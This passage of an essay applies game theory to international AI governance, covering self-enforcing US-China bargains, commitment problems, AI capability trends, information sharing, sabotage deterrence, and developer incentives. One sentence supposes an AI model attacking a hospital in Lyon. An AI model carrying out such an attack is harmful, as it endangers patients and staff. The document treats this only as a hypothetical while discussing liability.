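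A division that left laboratories entirely to their home governments would rely on each government to oversee them well. At present, that mostly means the United States and China. Having only two parties makes negotiation easier, but in Polborn's model a race can be most dangerous when there are two competitors.

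## Why the parties would keep or break the bargain

The United States and China would each have to rely on the other to supervise its own laboratories, and no court could punish a government that failed to. A bargain between them must therefore be *self-enforcing*, meaning that each side keeps it because that side would lose more than it gained by breaking it. Whether that is possible depends largely on how much a government can gain by cheating before the other side notices and responds.

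### Restraint without an enforcer

Suppose Washington and Beijing promise to test models for the most dangerous abilities and otherwise to leave each other's rules alone. A government could cheat by secretly letting its developers skip the tests. Each gets *R* = 3 a year while both keep the bargain, and *P* = 1 a year once it has broken down. A government that cheats while the other keeps the bargain gets *T* = 5, and the other gets 0. If they dealt with each other only once, both would cheat, as in any Prisoner's Dilemma.

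But they will meet again next year. Suppose each keeps the bargain until the other cheats, and then never trusts it again. Let *w* be the weight a government gives next year's payoff compared with this year's. Keeping the bargain forever is worth *R* + *wR* + *w*²*R* and so on, which adds up to *R*/(1 − *w*). Cheating brings *T* once and *P* every year afterwards, for a total of *T* + *wP*/(1 − *w*). Keeping the bargain is at least as good if

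*w* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With these numbers the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5, so a government keeps its word if it cares at least half as much about next year as about this year. If cheating goes undetected for two years, the cheater collects *T* twice, and *w*² must be at least 0.5.

| Gain from cheating (*T*) | Cheating noticed after one year | Cheating noticed after two years |
|---|---|---|
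| 5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

Faster detection can therefore preserve a bargain when the temptation is large. A government with a yearly weight of 0.7 would cheat at a *T* of 12 if inspectors came once a year. With inspections every three months, its weight on the next period would be about 0.91, and it would keep the bargain. This works only if the gains from cheating build up gradually, because inspectors who arrive after a rival has taken a decisive lead are too late.

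The weight a government gives the next round depends on both its patience and the chance that there will be a next round. A government that discounts next year by 10%, and sees a 40% chance that one side will have won for good by then, gives it a weight of only 0.54. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) describes the extreme case of two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Repetition can't help them, because the one who is shot can't retaliate. The more firmly governments believe that a lead in AI will be decisive, the closer they come to the gunslingers' position.

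### Punishments that governments would carry out

A country can threaten never to trust a cheat again, but both sides would lose if it carried out the threat. They would do better to forgive the breach and start afresh, and a potential cheat knows this. The economist Scott Barrett, who studies environmental treaties, therefore requires punishments that countries would still carry out even if they could renegotiate. In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998), he uses a strategy called Getting-Even, in which a country that has cheated must cooperate for as long as it cheated while the others take advantage of its cooperation.

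One of Barrett's examples shows how much the number of countries matters. A country that shows restraint loses 4 but gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 3. If two countries both show restraint, each gets 2. If one cheats, it gets 3 that year, but as punishment it must show restraint alone the next year, when it gets −1. The other country gets 3 in the punishment year, more than the 2 it would get by forgiving the cheater, so it will insist on the punishment.

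With three countries, full restraint gives each a payoff of 5. If two of them punish the third for breaking the agreement, they get only 3 each, so they would rather forgive it. The threat of punishment is therefore not credible, and three countries cannot sustain the full restraint that two could. In another of Barrett's examples, 150 countries can cooperate, but each gives up 149 through restraint and ends up with a net gain of only 1. He concludes that treaties of this kind work worst where countries most need them.

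This is discouraging for a three-way bargain among the United States, the European Union and China. But the countries in Barrett's model can punish a cheater only by abandoning restraint, which hurts everyone. Real governments can target the offender, for example by withholding chips or closing a market. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries that stay out, and nearly every country has joined. Cooperation was also easier in that case because rich countries would have banned the chemicals anyway. A short list of precautions that each AI power already wants for its own safety would have the same advantage.

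Barrett also finds that once a treaty can stop countries from leaving, it can stop them from cheating without further measures, since the worst a member can do is behave like an outsider. But he assumes that countries can see what the others do. A government might cheat on an AI agreement inside a laboratory for years without the others noticing, though they would know if it left.

*Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (Barrett, 2016) finds that states coordinate fairly easily but struggle to enforce cooperation. A division between AI regimes involves both problems. Deciding which regulator handles a model sold in two markets is mostly a coordination problem, and once the rule is clear, neither side gains much by breaking it. Getting both sides to hold back a powerful model requires enforcement and is much harder, because each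 side is better off if only the other holds back. The boundaries between regimes could therefore outlast any agreement to slow down.

### When one side expects to fall behind

Rawls worried that a peace will fail when power shifts. Fearon describes this more exactly as a *commitment problem*, in which a party cannot credibly promise to keep a bargain once it has grown stronger. The two sides may fight even when they know each other's strength and intentions perfectly. A declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, when its rival can demand more, even if it does not fear an attack.

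*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) works out how large a shift in power must be for the declining state to fight. Two states divide a benefit worth 1 in every period. Either can start a fight, which permanently destroys a fraction *d* of the benefit and gives the winner the rest. If both states care enough about the future, the declining one fights when Δ(1 − *d*) is greater than *d*, where Δ is the rise in its rival's chance of winning.

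Suppose a fight destroys 20% of the benefit, and the rising state's chance of winning is about to go from 40% to 70%. If the declining state fights now, it expects 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 per period. If it waits, its rival will demand 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, which leaves 0.44. The rising state can try to prevent a fight by giving up the whole benefit in the first period, but the declining state would still fight if it valued the next period at more than about 93% of the current one. If its rival's chance rose only to 60%, waiting would leave the declining state 0.52, so it would keep the peace.

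Patience therefore has opposite effects in the two models. It helps governments resist cheating in one, but in the other it makes a declining government care more about the worse terms it will face later.

How much the fight would destroy matters just as much. If it destroyed half of everything, no shift in power could make it worthwhile, which is somewhat reassuring about war between nuclear powers. But a fight that destroyed only 5% would be worth starting over a shift of little more than five percentage points. Export controls, sanctions and covert sabotage destroy much less than war, so a government that thinks it is losing ground is more likely to use them to break a bargain. But they rarely settle a contest for good, whereas a fight in Powell's model does, so they are less tempting than they would be if they did.

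Germany's position in 1914 illustrates the commitment problem. Its leaders feared that Russia would soon be strong enough to press Austria harder in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have held it to that promise later. Fearon thinks this made Germany's leaders more willing to risk war, though he does not think it alone caused the First World War. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies his argument to states close to building superhuman AI, and considers the commitment problem a bigger danger than states' uncertainty about each other's strength.

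A rising state can sometimes solve the problem by limiting its own strength. In the old European balance of power, states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) proposes a similar pact for technology, in which the laggard gives up one dangerous line of work and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the gains from winning are large, the pact works only if the gap between the two is the right size. A laggard that has nearly caught up would probably rather race, and a leader that is far ahead has little reason to share its discoveries.

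A concession can itself shift power. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands, partly because it expected him to use them to demand more. Similarly, a country that receives advanced chips in return for restraint can use them to catch up. Powell finds that a series of small concessions can keep the peace if each changes the balance of power only slightly, while a single concession that changes it a lot can cause the fight it was meant to prevent. If Washington ever traded chips for restraint, it would do better to release them in small batches.

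### How quickly a bargain could go out of date

METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled human would take. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimated that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks.

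At that rate, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year. If a treaty took 18 months to negotiate, they would be 32 times as long when it came into force as when talks began. If officials set a threshold today at 100 hours, nearly four times the current best, models would cross it in about seven months.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, that equals more than four months of progress. Negotiators can therefore rely on the trend more than on any particular horizon estimate. The trend might still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which the reanalysis could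 not rule out. A longer horizon on software tasks also does not show how much better a model has become at helping someone make a pathogen.

Rapid progress at the frontier soon makes a fixed threshold obsolete, but it does not necessarily create a commitment problem, which depends on the gap between rivals. Suppose a Chinese developer is 7.2 months behind an American one, and the time horizons of both developers' models double every 3.6 months. The American model's horizon is now four times as long as the Chinese model's. In a year, both horizons will be about ten times as long as they are today, but the ratio between them will be the same, so neither side will have a new reason to act before it is too late.

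The gap would widen if the leader's models sped up its research. METR looked for signs of this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

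If the American developer's doubling time fell to 1.8 months, and the Chinese developer's followed 7.2 months later, the ratio between their horizons would rise from 4 to 16 and then level off. Powell's declining state fears a shift that large and fast. But laggards can copy published methods, learn from the leader's models or steal them, so faster research at one company might not give its country a growing lead.

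A bargain would go out of date more slowly if governments agreed on a procedure, such as a joint review of thresholds every three months, instead of a fixed number. But they would then be negotiating almost constantly, and whichever side had strengthened its position since the last review could ask for better terms.

### What rivals should know about each other

Governments need information to detect cheating, but some kinds of information can make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and more safety slows the team down. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its system causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety level.

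Suppose two teams each consider a win by the other as bad as a disaster, and both know that one leads by 0.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the laggard could win by choosing just under 0.3. To be sure of winning, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.2, which makes the chance of disaster 80%. With a lead of 0.8, it could choose a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster would be only 20%. The leader could also choose more safety if the teams were less hostile. If each team thought a safe win by the other was half as good as its own, a leader ahead by 0.2 could choose a safety level of 0.4.

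A team that knows the race is close will cut safety sharply, while one that doesn't know has to allow that it may be well ahead. Armstrong and colleagues find that, overall, the more teams know about each other's capabilities, the greater the danger. Their teams race once and can't make agreements, so the result is a reason for caution about publishing capabilities but not for rejecting all monitoring.

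*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) presents a later, less pessimistic model, which allows for races in which a small lead improves a state's chances without guaranteeing victory. The more decisive a small lead is, the more dangerous the race usually becomes. Learning about a rival's capabilities can reduce the danger if the rivals turn out to be far apart, because they then compete less, or increase it if they turn out to be close. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a laggard facing a moderately hostile rival waits until it has caught up to use a risky technology, while a capable laggard with a bitter enemy is more likely to gamble.

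Governments also can't easily reveal their capabilities, even when it would help. Fearon recounts that before their war in 1904, Japan knew much better than Russia how well its army could fight. Russia refused to compromise because it thought Japan would not dare attack. Japan could not simply announce its strength, because Russia would not have believed it, and explaining its plans would have made them less likely to work.

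If Beijing learns that American developers test their models before using them and that someone has the authority to stop a release, it has less reason to fear an accident and no new reason to speed up. Sheehan wants talks to produce this kind of awareness, and the incident channel agreed in September could add to it. But information about safeguards often reveals capabilities too.

| Information | How it helps the bargain | How it could do harm |
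|---|---|---|
| A model's test scores | Shows whether it has crossed a threshold | Can reveal that the race is close |
| Whether a developer ran the agreed tests, and who can stop a release | Shows compliance | Little, if it leaves out the results |
| Detailed test methods | Help the other side find dangers | Can teach dangerous skills |
| How developers protect models from theft | Reassures a rival that criminals won't get them | Can help a thief |

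Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examine which kinds of joint research carry the least risk. They favour shared protocols and ways to check that the other side is doing what it promised. They are more worried about joint tests for weapons-related abilities, which could expose national secrets. One precedent comes from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear explosions. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons.

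AI safeguards are seldom that easy to separate from what they guard. When METR assessed Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. An American reader may trust METR, but a Chinese official would be relying on an American organisation's judgement of an American company without seeing the evidence. A bargain between rivals would need inspectors whom both sides trusted to see such evidence and keep it secret.

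### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a way for rival states to keep the peace without trust. They expect a state that sees a rival making a bid for AI dominance to sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, with strikes on data centres. Since each side can do this to the other, neither should expect such a bid to succeed. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and argue that it already describes the relationship between the great powers. To make this arrangement more stable, they want governments to make clear what they would respond to and how, build data centres away from cities, and allow some inspection.

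The proposal addresses the commitment problem. Fearon notes that a declining state would not need to fight now if it were sure it could resist its rival's demands later. A state that can always disable its rival's most dangerous project has that assurance, so it does not need to fight now.

But sabotage requires a state to recognise the project in time. A training run that could produce a decisive advantage may look much like an ordinary one from outside, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Suppose a state would lose 100 if its rival succeeded, sabotage works half the time, and the state would lose 10 to retaliation either way. It should sabotage the project if it thinks the project has more than a 20% chance of success. If its intelligence agency estimates 25% when the truth is 15%, the state would start a conflict it should have avoided. If the agency estimates 15% when the truth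 is 25%, the state would let the project go ahead when it should have sabotaged it.

Sabotage also only delays a developer that has copies of its model elsewhere. The saboteur would have to attack repeatedly, while the developer hid its work better and spread it over more sites. Powell points out that a state may prefer to fight once if deterring its rival forever would be too great a burden.

Both sides may also want to strike first. Fearon shows that no peaceful bargain can hold if the advantage of attacking first is greater than the two sides' combined losses from fighting. Suppose a state has a 70% chance of winning if it moves first and 40% if it moves second. If each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of the prize by fighting, win or lose, the advantage of 30 points exceeds the combined loss of 20, and at least one side will want to attack however the prize is divided. If each would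 lose 20%, a bargain is possible. Fearon doubts that leaders often face a first-strike advantage large enough to rule out any bargain, and thinks such advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle. Even so, cheap and deniable cyberattacks reduce the losses from fighting, which makes the problem worse.

MAIM might prevent a bid for total dominance, but it fits badly with a division in which each regime leaves the others alone. To be ready for sabotage, Chinese and American agencies would have to spy on each other's laboratories constantly and maintain access to their computers. An ordinary intrusion could then look like the start of an attack. The threat of sabotage is more plausible as a last resort that both governments know about than as the main reason to keep a bargain.

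### When developers would uphold a division

Developers help sustain a division when they follow each market's rules and don't ask their home government to attack foreign rules. Researchers still know little about what makes developers do so. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists how dealings between companies, users and regulators affect safety investment as a question for future research.

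Access to a large market is probably the most dependable reason to keep the bargain. The formula for governments also applies to a developer that would permanently lose a market if officials caught it breaking the rules. Suppose the market is worth 10 a year and compliance costs 3. The developer gets 7 a year by complying, or 10 for one year and nothing afterwards by cheating, so it complies if it values next year's profit at least 0.3 times as much as this year's. If the market were worth only 4, the threshold would be 0.75. The threat of losing a large market can therefore keep some developers compliant when the threat of losing a small one would not, provided officials would really carry it out, which depends on the choice between enforcement and tolerance discussed earlier.

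A valuable market also gives a developer a reason to fight its rules politically. An American company that expects to sell in Europe for decades might pay lobbyists to persuade Washington to threaten tariffs over the AI Act. If the lobbying had a one-in-four chance of saving the company 3 a year, it would be worth 0.75 a year on average, and a patient company would be the most willing to pay for it. The company could follow every European rule while helping to undermine the division.

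Developers depend even more on their home governments, which can deny them chips, contracts or permission to export. Anthropic obeyed the June order although it disagreed with it. This dependence makes a developer follow its government's policy, whatever that is, so it helps sustain a division while the government wants one and helps the government undermine it otherwise.

Liability, the duty to pay for harm, gives developers a reason to be careful wherever courts can reach them. It works best for ordinary harms that victims can trace to a particular model. Suppose a company worth 50 runs a 1% risk each year of an accident that would do 1,000 in damage. The expected harm is 10 a year, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only 0.5. A precaution that cost 2 and removed the risk would be well worth the money to the public but not to the company. Compulsory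 insurance could narrow this gap, though insurers are unlikely to cover a whole catastrophe. If a model attacked a hospital in Lyon, the hospital would also have to prove which model did it and then collect damages abroad, perhaps from a developer that had given the model away. Liability is weakest against the harms that would most strain a division.

These incentives have little effect on a developer that doesn't expect to be in business next year, or that expects to be too far ahead by then for anyone to punish. Access to foreign markets matters less to a developer that can gain more by using its best model for research than by selling it. Only its home government could then make it keep the bargain, and that government might want the research to continue.
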